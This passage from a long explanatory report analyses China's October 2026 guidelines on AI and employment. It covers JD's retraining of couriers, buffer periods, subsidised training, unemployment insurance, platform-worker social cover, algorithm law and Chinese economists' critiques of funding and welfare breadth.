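Even on the higher figure, about six in seven workers would need to do something else. Repair work could not easily employ them all, because robots save labour only if each engineer maintains many of them. If a robot did the work of one courier and an engineer could maintain 20 robots, replacing all 700,000 workers would create 35,000 repair jobs. JD also plans to service other companies' robots, which would create more repair jobs, but the market is still small. One forecast puts China's sales of humanoid robots at about 28,000 in 2026.

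Wang Xiaojuan (2026), in *京东70万蓝领的涅槃账本*, doubts that the retraining can work for most of JD's 700,000 blue-collar workers. Couriers rely on stamina and knowledge of their routes, while repairing robots requires some knowledge of mechanics and electronics. Wang expects the courses to identify a minority who can move into technical jobs. But robots still can't easily deliver to old buildings without lifts, and Wang thinks people and machines will share deliveries for the next five to ten years. If so, JD has started early enough to learn from its first few groups of trainees.

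Liu has promised more than a buffer period. In May he told staff that JD would not dismiss any front-line worker replaced by robots, according to Ruofeng (2026), in *刘强东：将来根本不需要快递员 送70万兄弟去培训*. But a promise in a speech is hard to enforce, and JD could keep this one while employing far fewer people by not replacing couriers who resign.

### Why companies might owe more than severance

Zhang argues that a company should pay for the costs it imposes on others when it adopts AI. The company keeps the efficiency gains, while the worker and the public bear the costs of a job search, outdated skills and gaps in social insurance. Economists call such costs negative externalities. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river without paying for the damage. If the company does not pay, it may go ahead with a project whose total costs to society exceed its benefits.

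Employers can answer that they already pay severance, and in the example above the worker's 40,000 yuan is more than the 26,000 yuan she loses. But severance depends on length of service, which has little to do with how long it takes to find another job. A colleague on the same wage with one year's service would get 8,000 yuan towards the same loss. A buffer period could cover the shortfall if its length depended on a person's chances of finding work, although that would be harder to administer than a fixed number of months.

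The comparison with pollution also has limits. An employee, unlike someone living beside the factory's river, signed a contract that the company may end under certain conditions. Some of the savings from AI may also reach customers through lower prices. Zhang's argument is strongest for the cost to the unemployment insurance fund, because other employers and their staff pay into it and have no say in the company's decision.

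### Can small firms afford it?

Zhang accepts that few companies have JD's cash or profits, or a public reputation like JD's to protect, and wants public funds and social insurance to cover part of the cost. Knews likewise says companies, society and individuals should share it.

Some employers, such as makers of AI-generated short dramas, could contribute little. Hong Ping, who runs one such company, told China Newsweek that a filmed short drama used to cost about 500,000 yuan, while an AI-animated one costs 50,000. One worker's longer paid period would cost an extra 24,000 yuan, nearly half the budget of an AI-animated drama. The magazine reported that more than 90 percent of small and medium-sized producers made no money in the first half of 2026.

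Even small firms could tell workers early. A sensible rule might therefore require notice from every employer and extra pay only from larger ones. Many small firms have no other job to offer, so their workers would depend on outside help with training and job searches.

Some employers will hesitate to give notice, because announcing job cuts caused by AI can damage their reputation. This autumn a rumour spread online that the chilli-sauce maker Lao Gan Ma had used AI to cut one group of workers from more than 600 to 48. The company denied it, but the story still became a trending topic. Announcing real cuts in advance could attract similar attention, and naming AI as the reason also carries legal risk.

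### Would a compulsory buffer discourage hiring?

If the government made buffer periods compulsory, employers would take the cost into account before hiring anyone. Suppose a company sees a 30 percent chance that AI will take over a new employee's work within three years. A buffer period costing an extra 24,000 yuan would add 7,200 yuan to the expected cost of hiring them, or 2.5 percent of the 288,000 yuan they would earn over the three years.

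That is unlikely to stop a company from filling a post it badly needs, but it could deter one that is undecided. The cost would also fall most heavily on hiring for the jobs most exposed to AI, where beginners already have trouble getting in. A buffer period for existing staff does not help graduates who would have filled those jobs. New advertisements for traditional programming jobs fell by 8 percent in the first nine months of 2026 compared with a year earlier, according to figures from the recruitment site Liepin in China Newsweek.

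Companies have their own reason to keep recruiting some beginners. The research firm Gartner, cited in the Huxiu commentary, predicts that three-quarters of supply-chain organisations that suspend entry-level hiring in 2026 will be paying at least 15 percent more for staff by 2030. This forecast covers one field, but the reasoning applies more widely, since a company that trains no beginners must later compete for experienced people whom others have trained.

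The government could prevent most of the reduction in hiring by paying for the buffer period, but taxpayers would then cover part of the cost of decisions that save companies money.

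## What training, income support and legal protection can workers expect?

Workers whose employers offer no buffer period have to rely on public support. Tasks 8 to 14 of the guidelines promise them subsidised training, help finding a job and, if they are insured, unemployment benefit. Nearly all of this support existed before October 2026. Unemployment benefit is lower than the minimum wage, and only about one in five of the urban unemployed seems to receive it.

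### A training campaign that was already running

Task 9 builds on "Skills Light Up the Future" (技能照亮前程), a national campaign for rural migrant workers, graduates without jobs, the registered unemployed and people with particular difficulty finding work, according to CCTV News (央视新闻). The human resources and finance ministries launched it in March 2025, and it runs until the end of 2027. Courses should be based on employers' actual vacancies and end with a skills test and help finding a job.

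Lexiscn's *China to Launch Large-scale Vocational Skills Enhancement Training* (2025) reported that the government planned to subsidise training for more than 30 million people over three years. The government provided over 11 million places in 2025, according to Economic Information Daily, and over 8 million in the first nine months of 2026, according to Qiu's *前三季度 超800万人次接受补贴性培训* (2026). The goal of 10 million places a year until 2030 is therefore slightly below the current pace. The figures count places, so a person who takes two courses is counted twice.

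One of the campaign's five special drives for 2026 covers AI. The others cover young people's skills, care work for migrant workers, electric vehicles, and the "low-altitude economy" of drones and light aircraft. China is short of experienced vehicle technicians, for example, so a dismissed clerk might find work sooner through one of these drives than through an AI course.

Under task 9, local governments are to design digital courses around demand in the AI job market and encourage graduates, migrant workers and the unemployed to take them. At a press conference on 10 October, the human resources ministry described three kinds of AI training: general AI education for all workers, digital engineering courses for people in specialised jobs, and AI courses for students (人民日报海外版, *今年前9个月，城镇新增就业1052万人*, 2026).

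In Task 8, the General Office encourages universities and vocational schools to open AI subjects faster than usual, add short "micro-majors" and let technology companies help design courses. This may help current students, but someone who has just lost a job can seldom spend several years on a degree.

### Courses in Shanghai and Shenzhen

Shanghai offers a certificate for "AI promoters" (人工智能推介官). The course lasts 40 class hours, about a week of full-time study, and at most half of it may be online. People can take it through their employer, a district project or a scheme for particular groups, each with its own rules on subsidies, according to the Beijing News.

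In August, a neighbourhood in the city's Yangpu district held two information sessions about the course. Jobseekers asked how a promoter differs from an AI trainer and whether the certificate would lead straight to a job. An organiser called the trainer AI's "tutor" and the promoter its "bridge", and said the certificate was a starting point. This was fair, because a week's study can teach a former accounts clerk to use AI tools but will hardly qualify her for a new profession. One older jobseeker with few skills and little confidence also received individual counselling, which may have helped her more than the certificate.

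Shenzhen ties training to jobs by supporting "skills chains", in which a leading company works with other employers, schools and training organisations. To qualify, the company must show that it can bring in at least five other firms and that the chain can provide at least 300 jobs. Shenzhen encourages the partners to build training centres together and base courses on real production work. The 300-job minimum is a condition for selection and does not measure how many trainees have been placed.

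Employer-linked training of this kind is still rare. By the end of September 2026, China's 379 skills chains, involving 3,190 companies, had trained 280,000 people. Even if all of them were trained this year, they would amount to only about 3.5 percent of the subsidised places.

### Does retraining lead to work?

The ministry counts training places and certificates, not trainees' jobs or pay. To measure the effect of a course, researchers have to compare people who took it with similar people who did not, because many trainees would have found work anyway.

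*Evaluating Job Training in Two Chinese Cities* (Bidani, Blunch, Goh and colleagues, 2009) is one of the few studies to do this in China. It compared workers who retrained after the mass layoffs at state-owned companies around the turn of the century with laid-off workers who did not. Retraining helped people find jobs in Wuhan but had little effect in Shenyang. Shenyang is in the north-eastern industrial belt, where the layoffs were especially severe, and retraining is of limited use where few employers are hiring. But the workers were not assigned to courses at random, so those who signed up may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not observe.

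International evidence is more encouraging, though the benefits of training take time to appear. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined the results of more than 200 evaluations of employment programmes around the world. On average, training raised the chance of having a job by about 2 percentage points in the first year after the programme, and by between 6 and 7 points after two years or more. The early effect is smaller partly because people on a course have less time to look for work. None of these programmes was designed for workers displaced by today's AI, which could also automate the jobs that workers retrain for before the training pays off.

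Suppose 100 people take a training course. Sixty of them would have found work without it, and the course raises that number to 67. Officials could truthfully report that 67 percent of trainees found jobs, although the course helped only seven of them.

This matters for how governments pay for training. Fujian province subsidises a set of courses of at least 20 hours if trainees earn a recognised skills certificate. It adds 600 yuan for each trainee who then finds work. For the imaginary class, the bonuses would total 40,200 yuan, or about 5,700 yuan for each additional person in work. That would still be good value if the jobs lasted. But a provider that benefits from the bonus has a reason to enrol people who are easy to place and avoid the older workers who most need help.

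What a course teaches probably matters as much as how it is funded. Shen Wei, a linguist at Central China Normal University, argues in China Youth Daily that displaced workers should move into related occupations that use their existing experience, and that it makes no sense to ask everyone to become an algorithm developer. Yuchen's move from answering JD's customers to improving its chatbot fits this advice. The advice is harder to follow when AI has also taken over the related occupation, as it did for Guo, the subtitle translator.

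### Who can claim unemployment benefit, and how much is it?

Under the Social Insurance Law, a worker can receive unemployment insurance only if she and her employer have paid contributions for at least a year, she lost her job involuntarily, and she has registered as unemployed and is looking for work.

Under the second condition, workers still qualify if they accept a departure that the employer proposed or if their fixed-term contract expires, but usually not if they resign. A worker whose company pressures her into signing a resignation letter can therefore lose the benefit as well as her severance.

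Provinces set the amount of unemployment benefit, which must be above the local minimum living allowance and below the minimum wage. It does not depend on the person's previous earnings. The law allows up to 12 months of benefit for people with one to five years of contributions, up to 18 months for five to ten years, and up to 24 months for ten years or more. The insurance fund also pays claimants' health-insurance contributions.

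In Sichuan province, the unemployment benefit is 90 percent of the minimum wage, up from 80 percent, according to 金融界's *每收入100元就要花掉97.4元，失业保险基金紧平衡成常态，谁最受影响？* (2026). The minimum wage in Chengdu, the provincial capital, rose to 2,330 yuan a month in January 2025, so the benefit there is 2,097 yuan (about 310 US dollars) a month. That would replace 26 percent of the pay of a customer-service worker who earned 8,000 yuan a month.

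The table shows what she and three other people in Chengdu would receive if each spent six months looking for a job paying 8,000 yuan a month. It assumes the two employees earned that amount and were lawfully dismissed.

| Person | Severance (yuan) | Six months' benefit (yuan) | Total (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with six years' service and insurance | 48,000 | 12,582 | 60,582 |
| Employee dismissed after 11 months in a first job | 8,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
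| Graduate whom no company has hired | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Courier who never had a labour contract | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experienced employee receives more than the 48,000 yuan she would have earned in those six months, mainly because of her severance. The other three get little or nothing. AI is probably affecting beginners most, since Chinese companies seem to be using it mostly to hire fewer of them, but the system gives them the least support.

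Task 12 does not change any of these rules. The help it promises displaced workers is career advice, training, job recommendations and support for starting a business.

### Why most unemployed people receive nothing

At the end of 2025, 5.57 million people were drawing on the unemployment-insurance fund, 20.3 percent more than a year earlier, according to 财新网's *2025年失业保险发放1616亿元保生活待遇 同比增长超30%* (2026). The ministry does not publish this as a share of the unemployed, but a rough estimate is a little over a fifth. This assumes about 26 million unemployed people, based on the roughly 473 million people with jobs in China's towns and cities at the end of 2024 and the average surveyed unemployment rate of 5.2 percent in 2025. The insurance and survey figures are based on different definitions of unemployment, so the true share could be somewhat higher or lower.

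The rules exclude some of the other four-fifths because they resigned or have used up their benefit. A commenter quoted in Mangmang's *站在2025回头望* had been out of work for almost a year, could not claim benefits, and wondered whether the official statistics included people like them. The statistics include such people if they are looking for work, because the survey does not depend on who receives benefits.

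New graduates who have never had a job cannot have paid contributions for a year, so the state offers them services instead of money. The Beijing News reports that under a scheme known as "1131", each jobless graduate should get at least one explanation of the available policies, one career guidance session, three job recommendations, and one place on a training course or work placement. Three recommendations are modest help, because there are now fewer openings for beginners.

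Migrant workers can join the insurance through a formal job, but many work on building sites or in small workshops for employers who have never enrolled them. 东方财富网's *前三季度城镇调查失业率平均值为5.2％ 与上年同期持平* (2026) reported that about 193 million rural people were working away from their home areas at the end of September 2026. The unemployment rate for workers with rural registration from other areas looks low, at 5.0 percent, but it leaves out those who have gone back to their villages.

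People in flexible employment are generally outside the scheme too, because it relies on employers to pay part of the contributions. The government does not seem to plan a large change. It aims to raise membership from 251 million in September 2026 to 255 million in 2030, an increase equal to just over 1% of the roughly 320 million people in flexible employment. Officials intend to find the new members mainly in small companies, social organisations and family businesses that employ staff.

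### Could the fund pay for more?

The fund has little room for more generous benefits at current contribution rates. It spent 216.5 billion yuan in 2025, about 9 billion more than it received. Caixin attributed the deficit to reduced contribution rates and a sharp rise in payments to the unemployed. In the first eight months of 2026 the fund had a small surplus, spending 97.4% of what it took in.

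It also had savings of 325 billion yuan at the end of 2025, enough for 18 months of spending at that year's rate. If the cost of supporting the unemployed doubled while income and other spending stayed the same, the annual deficit would be about 171 billion yuan, and the savings would last a little under two years. That is long enough to cover a sudden wave of layoffs, but not a lasting rise in unemployment.

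Provinces with low savings also cannot draw on the national total, because no mechanism moves surpluses between provinces. A province whose savings would cover less than a year is not allowed to pay companies to keep staff or subsidise workers who gain new skills. Some areas have been below that threshold for two years in a row. If AI caused large layoffs in such a province, people could still claim their benefits, but there would be no such payments to prevent further layoffs or encourage retraining.

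One possible source of money is the refund that companies get on their contributions if they lay off few workers, which cost 33.6 billion yuan in 2025. Tang Jue, an economist at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, and her team studied listed companies and found that the refund did very little to reduce layoffs. It goes mostly to companies that would have kept their staff anyway, and is too small to change what the rest do. She told the newspaper Time Weekly that the government could cut or end the refund and spend the money on the unemployed.

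Her evidence comes from listed companies, and the refund might matter more to a small firm that is short of cash. But if her result holds generally, the money would pay for about a million more people at the current average cost per recipient. Using it to raise everyone's benefit by a fifth would be harder, because the benefit in Sichuan would then exceed the minimum wage.

Researchers at Wuhan University see a longer-term reason to include flexible workers, because they project that the fund will otherwise run a deficit every year from 2044. Including these workers would bring in contributions, but officials would first have to decide when a courier who can log on to an app at any time counts as unemployed.

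### Pensions and injury cover for platform workers

Many displaced workers turn to delivery or ride-hailing because they can start quickly. Task 14 is meant to improve their social insurance. It covers pensions and injuries but does not mention unemployment.

The General Office encourages flexible and platform workers to join the pension scheme for urban employees, which pays much more than the basic scheme for residents. The obstacle is the cost. On insured pay of 5,000 yuan a month, an employee contributes 8 percent, or 400 yuan, and the employer adds 16 percent. A flexible worker who joins alone normally pays 20 percent, or 1,000 yuan. An office clerk who became a courier would therefore pay two and a half times as much to stay in the scheme.

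The human resources ministry wants workers, platforms and the businesses that use the labour to share this cost, but it has not announced how they would divide it. If a platform paid half of the 1,000 yuan, the courier would pay 500 yuan, only slightly more than an employee pays. But the platform could recover its half by paying less for each delivery. Officials would also need a way to divide the bill between companies when someone works through several apps.

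Injury cover is more developed. The pilot scheme began in July 2022 and expanded to every mainland province in July 2026. It covers ride-hailing, instant delivery and local freight on participating platforms. Jilin, for example, has 25 such platforms. By the end of September, 37.27 million people had been enrolled.

Ordinary injury insurance is designed for workers with a stable employer, so the pilot bases contributions on orders instead. The platform enrols workers on the days they work, pays a fee for each order, and settles the bill monthly. A rider who works for two participating apps on the same day is therefore covered on both. Vice-minister Li Zhong said that companies with more accidents could be charged higher contribution rates. This would give platforms a reason to stop setting delivery times that encourage dangerous riding.

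From 2027 the ministry plans to explore adding other industries with high risks and close control over workers. The scheme will still not help a courier who loses work to a delivery robot, because it insures against accidents, not a lack of orders.

### AI in job centres and arbitration

Under Task 10, officials are to explore systems that analyse people's circumstances and send them details of suitable policies, so that help reaches those who do not know they qualify. For instance, a system might detect that a woman's insurance contributions have stopped, then send her instructions for claiming benefit and details of a course near her home. It would miss a freelance illustrator who has lost all her clients, because she pays no such contributions.

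Task 11 calls for better analysis and matching on the national job platforms. The human resources ministry has already put more than 4,400 public employment offices and similar services on an online map, according to Guo Jun's *1至9月全国城镇新增就业1052万人* (2026). Good matching software could save jobseekers time, for example by directing a customer-service worker to a complaints department that needs the same skills. It cannot create vacancies, so in an occupation where AI has reduced hiring it will mainly help some applicants get ahead of others.

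The same task encourages companies to develop AI interviews and recruitment models, which could cause some of the discrimination that task 13 is meant to stop. If an employer has rarely hired anyone over 35, software trained on its past decisions may learn to reject older applicants, even if nobody programs it to consider age.

Officials are also to use AI more to mediate and arbitrate labour disputes. Arbitration is free for workers in China, and arbitrators should normally decide within 45 days, or 60 in complicated cases. AI could help a worker set out a claim or calculate the severance she is owed, and could help arbitrators find similar cases. This would be valuable to people like Guo, who may not have known she had a claim. The General Office did not specify which tasks AI should perform or how workers could challenge its mistakes.

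### What the law already says about algorithms at work

In task 13, the General Office promises action against the misuse of algorithms that leads to job discrimination, fake recruitment, or breaches of privacy and the right to rest. Officials are to act "in accordance with law", and most of the relevant law is several years old.

| Problem | Existing protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | The Employment Promotion Law bans it on grounds such as sex, ethnicity and religion, and lets victims sue | It does not name age, and applicants cannot see how software ranked them |
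| Fake recruitment | Employers and job sites must publish truthful information | Advertisers can disappear before officials act |
| Privacy | The Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of important automated decisions and refuse ones made by software alone | Employers can process some staff data without consent if they need it to manage personnel |
| Rest | The Labour Law limits working hours, and rules from 2022 require platforms to protect rest when algorithms assign work | The limits on hours apply to employees, not to most couriers |

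Discrimination by software is especially hard for one person to prove. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for jobs, and a program shortlists 100 of the men and 50 of the women. A rejected woman sees only her own result. An inspector with the full records would see that men were twice as likely to be shortlisted, and could check whether applicants' qualifications explained the difference. Task 13 does not give inspectors new powers to demand such records or require companies to test their software.

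Shen argues that companies need clearer responsibilities and should consult staff better as algorithms spread into hiring, assessment and the assignment of work. Under the existing rules, workers usually have to discover problems themselves and then complain. Officials are taking more initiative on fake recruitment. The ministry is pressing local authorities to supervise job websites more closely and plans to issue a notice on teaching graduates how to look for work safely.

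Even without algorithms, working hours can differ greatly from what the law requires. The standard week is 40 hours, and the Labour Law allows at most 36 hours of overtime a month. In September 2026, people employed by companies worked an average of 48.3 hours a week, or about 36 hours of overtime a month, so many must have worked more than the legal limit.

Couriers and drivers without labour contracts are waiting for separate rules. In January 2026 the human resources ministry said it would draw up measures on the basic rights of platform workers, setting minimum labour standards and specifying what companies must do to protect them. Zhang Chenggang, who directs a research centre on new forms of employment at Capital University of Economics and Business, told Economic Information Daily that the rules could set a clear minimum without causing companies to hire less. In October the ministry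 still listed the measures among its plans for 2026–2030. Until they are issued, office workers who lose their jobs to AI and start delivering meals will usually have no legal limit on their working hours.

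## What do Chinese economists say the strategy lacks?

Chinese economists who discuss AI and jobs mostly want the state to spread the gains more widely, through broader welfare, higher household incomes and a public claim on some of the profits. The October guidelines contain little of this, but few economists have criticised them directly. Several of the best-known statements came a day or two before the guidelines were published on 23 October, and most later ones are about AI and wages in general.

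### Cai Fang's "quiet period"

Cai Fang, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke on 21 October at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai. By then the General Office had signed the guidelines but not published them. According to a transcript, Cai said that national statistics did not yet show AI damaging employment, though there were some early signs in recruitment figures. He called this a short quiet period and said larger effects might follow.

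One reason is that, under the productivity J-curve, companies may cut jobs before the gains arrive. Another is that AI begins with relatively skilled work, so the people it displaces can only move down to less skilled jobs. Cai told the summit that two earlier technological shocks eventually created many new jobs, but this one could lower both productivity and incomes, China Youth Daily reported. If a programmer becomes a courier, for example, the software company may produce more per employee while the programmer produces less than before.

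In a Beijing Daily article on 2 November, which does not mention the guidelines, Cai suggested measuring job destruction by subtracting the net growth in urban employment from the official count of new urban jobs. If officials count 12 million new jobs but employment grows by 5 million, the estimate is 7 million jobs lost. Cai wrote that this gap had widened over the past decade or so while job creation stayed fairly steady. The gap includes jobs lost for any reason, and he attributed its growth to industrial restructuring as well as automation. In June he had told China Economic Net that AI was not the biggest source of disruption to employment.

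The idea of a quiet period is hard to test, because today's steady unemployment rate is consistent with both Cai's warning and a future without mass job losses. His case for preparing now does not depend on which is right, because a better unemployment-benefit system costs little extra in years when few people need it and would take too long to build after a wave of layoffs had begun.

### Four proposals

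Cai made four proposals at the summit, which Yicai reported in the most detail. He wants equal access to AI, especially for young people whose entry-level skills are losing value and for older workers who lack digital access or skills. He wants governments to use guidance, incentives and regulation to steer AI towards strengthening workers instead of replacing them. He also wants them to develop services for which demand is elastic but productivity is still low. Finally, he wants labour-market and welfare institutions, which China built around the employer, to be adapted to people who work without one.

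The guidelines include part of each proposal.

| Cai's proposal | Closest measures in the guidelines | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal access to AI | Equal use of data and algorithms for small firms (task 2), public online AI courses (task 9) | Measures specifically for older workers |
| Steering AI | Caution in labour-intensive industries (task 6), support for uses that create jobs (task 7) | Penalties for harmful uses |
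| Growing services | More business and consumer services (task 5) | A way to pay for work whose productivity cannot rise much |
| Adapting institutions | Pensions and injury cover for platform workers (task 14) | Unemployment cover and wider income support |

Cai gave his speech five days after the General Office signed the text, so this overlap does not mean that the drafters were following the speech. His earlier work may have had some influence. In June he called for an "employment-friendly model of development", a phrase that also appears in the title of the guidelines, but such phrases are common in Chinese policy writing.

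The proposal on services has the largest consequences for public spending, because Cai wants jobs and pay in these industries to depend less on each worker's productivity. Suppose a carer looks after four elderly people today and still looks after four in ten years, while wages elsewhere double. Her pay must roughly double too, or she will leave for another job, so the cost of caring for each person also roughly doubles. Families can afford that if AI has raised their incomes. But if most of the gains have gone to shareholders, the state must pay part of the bill or many caring jobs will not exist.

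### The Engels' pause

This autumn many Chinese scholars compared AI with the "Engels' pause" (恩格斯停顿), a period in early industrial Britain when output per worker rose but wages largely stagnated. Friedrich Engels described the poverty of English workers in an 1845 book, and the economic historian Robert Allen later named the pause after him. Allen found that output per worker grew 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew only 12 percent, according to Miao Yijing (2026) in *跨越“恩格斯停顿”的历史唯物主义解答*.

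If both figures were measured in the same prices, workers' share of output would have fallen by almost a quarter (1.12 ÷ 1.46 ≈ 0.77), for example from 60 percent to 46 percent.

Economic historians disagree about how large the gap was and what caused it. Gregory Clark's estimates of prices and pay imply faster growth in real wages, though Allen has defended the lower figures. In 2022 Nicholas Crafts accepted that output per worker had grown faster than the purchasing power of wages, but found that labour's share of national income had changed little. Both can be true because workers also buy goods they don't make. Suppose a weaver's wage stays the same while bread becomes 10 percent more expensive and cloth 30 percent cheaper. The wage now buys 9 percent less bread, but the mill has to sell 43 percent more cloth to cover it.

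If Crafts is right, taking more of the mill owners' profits would have done less to end the pause than Allen's figures suggest. In a modern equivalent, AI would make software and advertising very cheap while rent and childcare stayed expensive. Wages could then buy little more than before, even if companies kept no larger share of income.

Most of the Chinese writers assume the main problem is who gets the profits. Qi Hao (2026), in *人工智能时代“恩格斯停顿”的形成机制*, blames capitalism and cites the United States, where labour's share of income fell by five percentage points to 51.6 percent between 2000 and 2025. AI cannot explain most of that fall, because few companies used it widely until near the end of the period. Li and Wang are more cautious in their review, and conclude that AI's effect on inequality depends on which tasks it takes over, how companies reorganise and the institutions around them.

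Zhou Wen, an economist at Fudan University, uses the term "Engels' pause" more loosely. He warned of a new one in which too few people benefit from AI and imbalances in employment grow, and he also included ethical risks and struggles over technological sovereignty. Yicai's report of 26 October presented his views alongside the guidelines, but it was quoting an article about AI in general from the party newspaper Study Times. Zhou wants laws on deepfakes, privacy, copyright and algorithmic discrimination, which could prevent real harm, though most would do little to raise wages.

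Wang Song, a lecturer at the Central Party School, gave a more useful historical account at a seminar on 22 October, the day before publication. *AI时代别让“恩格斯停顿”重演* (2026) reports Wang's three reasons why rich countries left the Engels pause behind: workers won collective bargaining over wages, new kinds of work appeared, and rich countries took value from poorer ones through unequal trade. Wang thinks digital technology is now changing all three conditions, and wants formal arrangements for sharing the gains.

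Collective bargaining is the condition that a government could most easily influence. The General Office calls in task 13 for better ways to consult and coordinate over workers' rights, but does not mention bargaining over the gains from AI. Mário Centeno, a former governor of Portugal's central bank, warned the Bund Summit that AI tends to isolate workers from one another, which makes bargaining harder.

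### Wei Qijia's test for unnecessary replacement

At the same seminar as Wang, Wei Qijia made his proposal to sort new uses of AI by type and restrain unnecessary replacement of workers that brings no social benefit. In an August article, Cai similarly cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's distinction between "right" AI, which makes workers more capable, and "wrong" AI, which replaces them.

For example, a clerk might cost a company 96,000 yuan a year and, if dismissed, lose 40,000 yuan in wages during a five-month job search. If AI can do the same work for 90,000 yuan a year, the company saves 6,000 yuan a year and would take nearly seven years to save as much as the clerk lost. If the AI costs 10,000 yuan a year, the company saves 40,000 yuan in less than six months. Under Wei's test, officials would have a much better reason to restrain the first replacement than the second.

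However, officials rarely know these costs, and a company would have a reason to overstate its savings. AI prices also fall quickly, so a replacement that fails the test this year might pass it next year. The test would work better as a condition for subsidies and public contracts than as a general rule for private business, because companies seeking public money already have to justify their projects.

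### Who would pay?

The most direct criticism of the guidelines is that they lack stated funding. It comes from the AI-generated digest attached to Zhang and Fan's article, and no named economist seems to have made it. Cai had already written in June that the government should be the main funder of lifelong education and training. His article, like Zhou's, appeared in Study Times and is translated in Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*.

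A defender of the guidelines could reply that a policy document need not include a budget, and that finance officials can decide the sums once local plans exist. The state could probably afford a modest scheme. In the earlier example of a customer-service worker, a four-month buffer period cost 24,000 yuan more than the legal minimum. Paying that for a million workers would cost 24 billion yuan, less than the 33.6 billion yuan that the unemployment-insurance fund refunded to employers in 2025. But the General Office has not decided whether the state, the insurance fund or the employer should pay for such a scheme.

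### Household demand

Cai has warned repeatedly that AI could raise output faster than households' ability to buy it. In a July article he wrote that AI-driven growth should not combine strong supply with weak demand. His November article describes how that could happen. AI slows the growth of jobs and pay, weak social policies leave people unprotected, and households cut their spending, so companies cannot sell all the extra goods and services AI helps them produce. Cai borrows the American writer Steven Hill's term "economic singularity" for the point at which such damage becomes severe, and he thinks good policy can avoid it.

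The argument depends on who spends the money that companies save. Suppose employers in a city use AI to cut their wage bills by 100 million yuan a year. The workers would have spent 80 million of it, and the owners spend 30 million of their extra profits. Consumer spending then falls by 50 million yuan, unless lower prices or new investment make up the difference.

Lower costs and investment can both support demand. Su Jian, an economist at Peking University, told the October seminar that sewing machines and computers had lowered costs and so created new demand and new industries. China is also investing heavily in AI infrastructure, which supports demand while construction lasts. But a data centre eventually needs paying customers, and lower prices are little help to someone with no income. Task 5 promotes new kinds of consumer spending, while most of the support in task 12 is services,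 such as career advice, that do not give households more money to spend.

### Training people when jobs are scarce

Cai supports training but thinks teaching people to use AI is a stopgap. In his November article, he wrote that it can help people keep their jobs for a while but will suit only some workers in the long run, because AI keeps improving. He argued that people should increasingly learn skills that complement AI, and that the economy should eventually create more jobs that meet people's wish for a better quality of life. This criticism applies to much current policy, though he did not direct it at the AI courses in task 9.

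The problem is worse when employers are cutting recruitment, and Zhang Dandan told Caixin in June that they were. If 150 people compete for 100 openings, training changes who gets them, but 50 people still miss out unless companies hire more because workers are better trained.

Su would reply that this sometimes happens, since workers and technology adapt to each other. He favours retraining workers and lowering costs for small firms that want to try new ideas, which would add vacancies as well as candidates. The guidelines combine the two in a similar way. In task 8, the General Office also asks schools to develop students' exploratory and creative thinking, which is closer to the skills Cai has in mind.

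Access to training may matter as much as its content. Mark Pearson of the OECD told the summit that only about 20 percent of low-skilled workers in its member countries take part in training each year, compared with about 50 percent of high-skilled workers. If AI courses follow the same pattern, they will widen the gap between the two groups. The General Office set no target for how many low-skilled workers should take part.

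### How wide should welfare be?

Most unemployed people in China receive no unemployment benefit, and the guidelines do not change who qualifies. Cai argues that AI makes narrow eligibility rules harder to justify, because nobody can say with confidence which qualification will keep a person employed. In his June article, he used universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, as a reference point for reforming existing schemes. He suggested a more generous minimum living allowance for more people, a minimum wage closer to what people need to live on, and a basic pension for all older people regardless of contributions.

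Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University's School of Marxism argued more narrowly, in Yicai Global's coverage of the guidelines, that social security should give workers a stable income while industries change. That would go beyond task 12, which promises unemployment benefit only to insured people.

Cost is the main objection. Paying each of China's 323 million people aged 60 or over an extra 100 yuan a month would cost about 388 billion yuan a year (roughly 55 billion US dollars), more than the total savings of the unemployment-insurance fund. Cai accepts that reform should be gradual and stay within appropriate limits.

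Cai's list is also poorly suited to the people AI seems to be hurting most. A graduate who cannot find a first job is decades too young for a pension and, without a wage, would not benefit from a higher minimum wage. The living allowance depends on household income, so a graduate whose parents both work would probably not qualify. An allowance for first-time jobseekers would cost far less than a universal pension and reach this group directly, but neither his list nor the guidelines include one.

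### Task 15 and the profits from AI

Zhao Wen, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told the October seminar that AI companies earn excess profits with the help of public data and infrastructure, while the rules on pricing data and dividing the proceeds are still unclear. He wants clearer rules, more time for workers to adjust and more labour-friendly technology. At the Bund Summit, Ekkehard Ernst of the International Labour Organization also worried that a few companies are capturing the gains from AI and that competition will not easily take them away. One of his suggestions was a sovereign digital wealth fund, through which the public would own a share of those gains.

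The General Office addresses income distribution in Task 15, which mainly concerns pay for people with valuable skills. According to the Chinese text published by iFeng, officials are to guide companies towards pay systems suited to AI staff, improve incentives for top talent, and use a reference guide on minimum pay for skilled workers. They should also foster new forms of work based on AI agents. Finally, they should encourage companies to spend more on public-interest AI and open-source communities, so that more workers can take part in technical progress and benefit from it.

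An AI engineer could gain from these measures fairly soon, but a dismissed translator would gain only if she found a free AI tool that helped her earn more, because task 15 contains no tax, transfer or right to a share of profits. In task 14 the General Office promises to use AI's "dividends" to support jobs and livelihoods, but does not say how. Task 17 adds research on how AI affects income distribution, which suggests the government has not settled its policy.

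Some of these omissions have a good legal reason. Only the national legislature can create a tax or authorise its rate, so the General Office could not have imposed one on AI profits. Companies already pay tax on their profits. If a company replaces a clerk paid 8,000 yuan a month and its annual profit rises by 80,000 yuan, it pays 20,000 yuan more in tax at the standard rate of 25 percent, or 12,000 yuan if it has official high-tech status and pays 15 percent. But the clerk and her employer together paid 23,040 yuan a year into the pension scheme. If she is out of work for a year, the state loses more in pension contributions than it gains in profits tax.

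The state could also share in the profits as an owner. Task 3 directs government investment funds to support AI companies, and some of those investments may become very valuable. Miao goes further and treats public ownership as the basis for sharing the gains from technology. But workers may still receive none of the returns, because the government could reinvest them all in more AI companies, and the guidelines don't reserve a part for training or benefits. A rule reserving a part would be a modest version of Ernst's fund and would not require a new tax.

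### Is the fear of displacement exaggerated?

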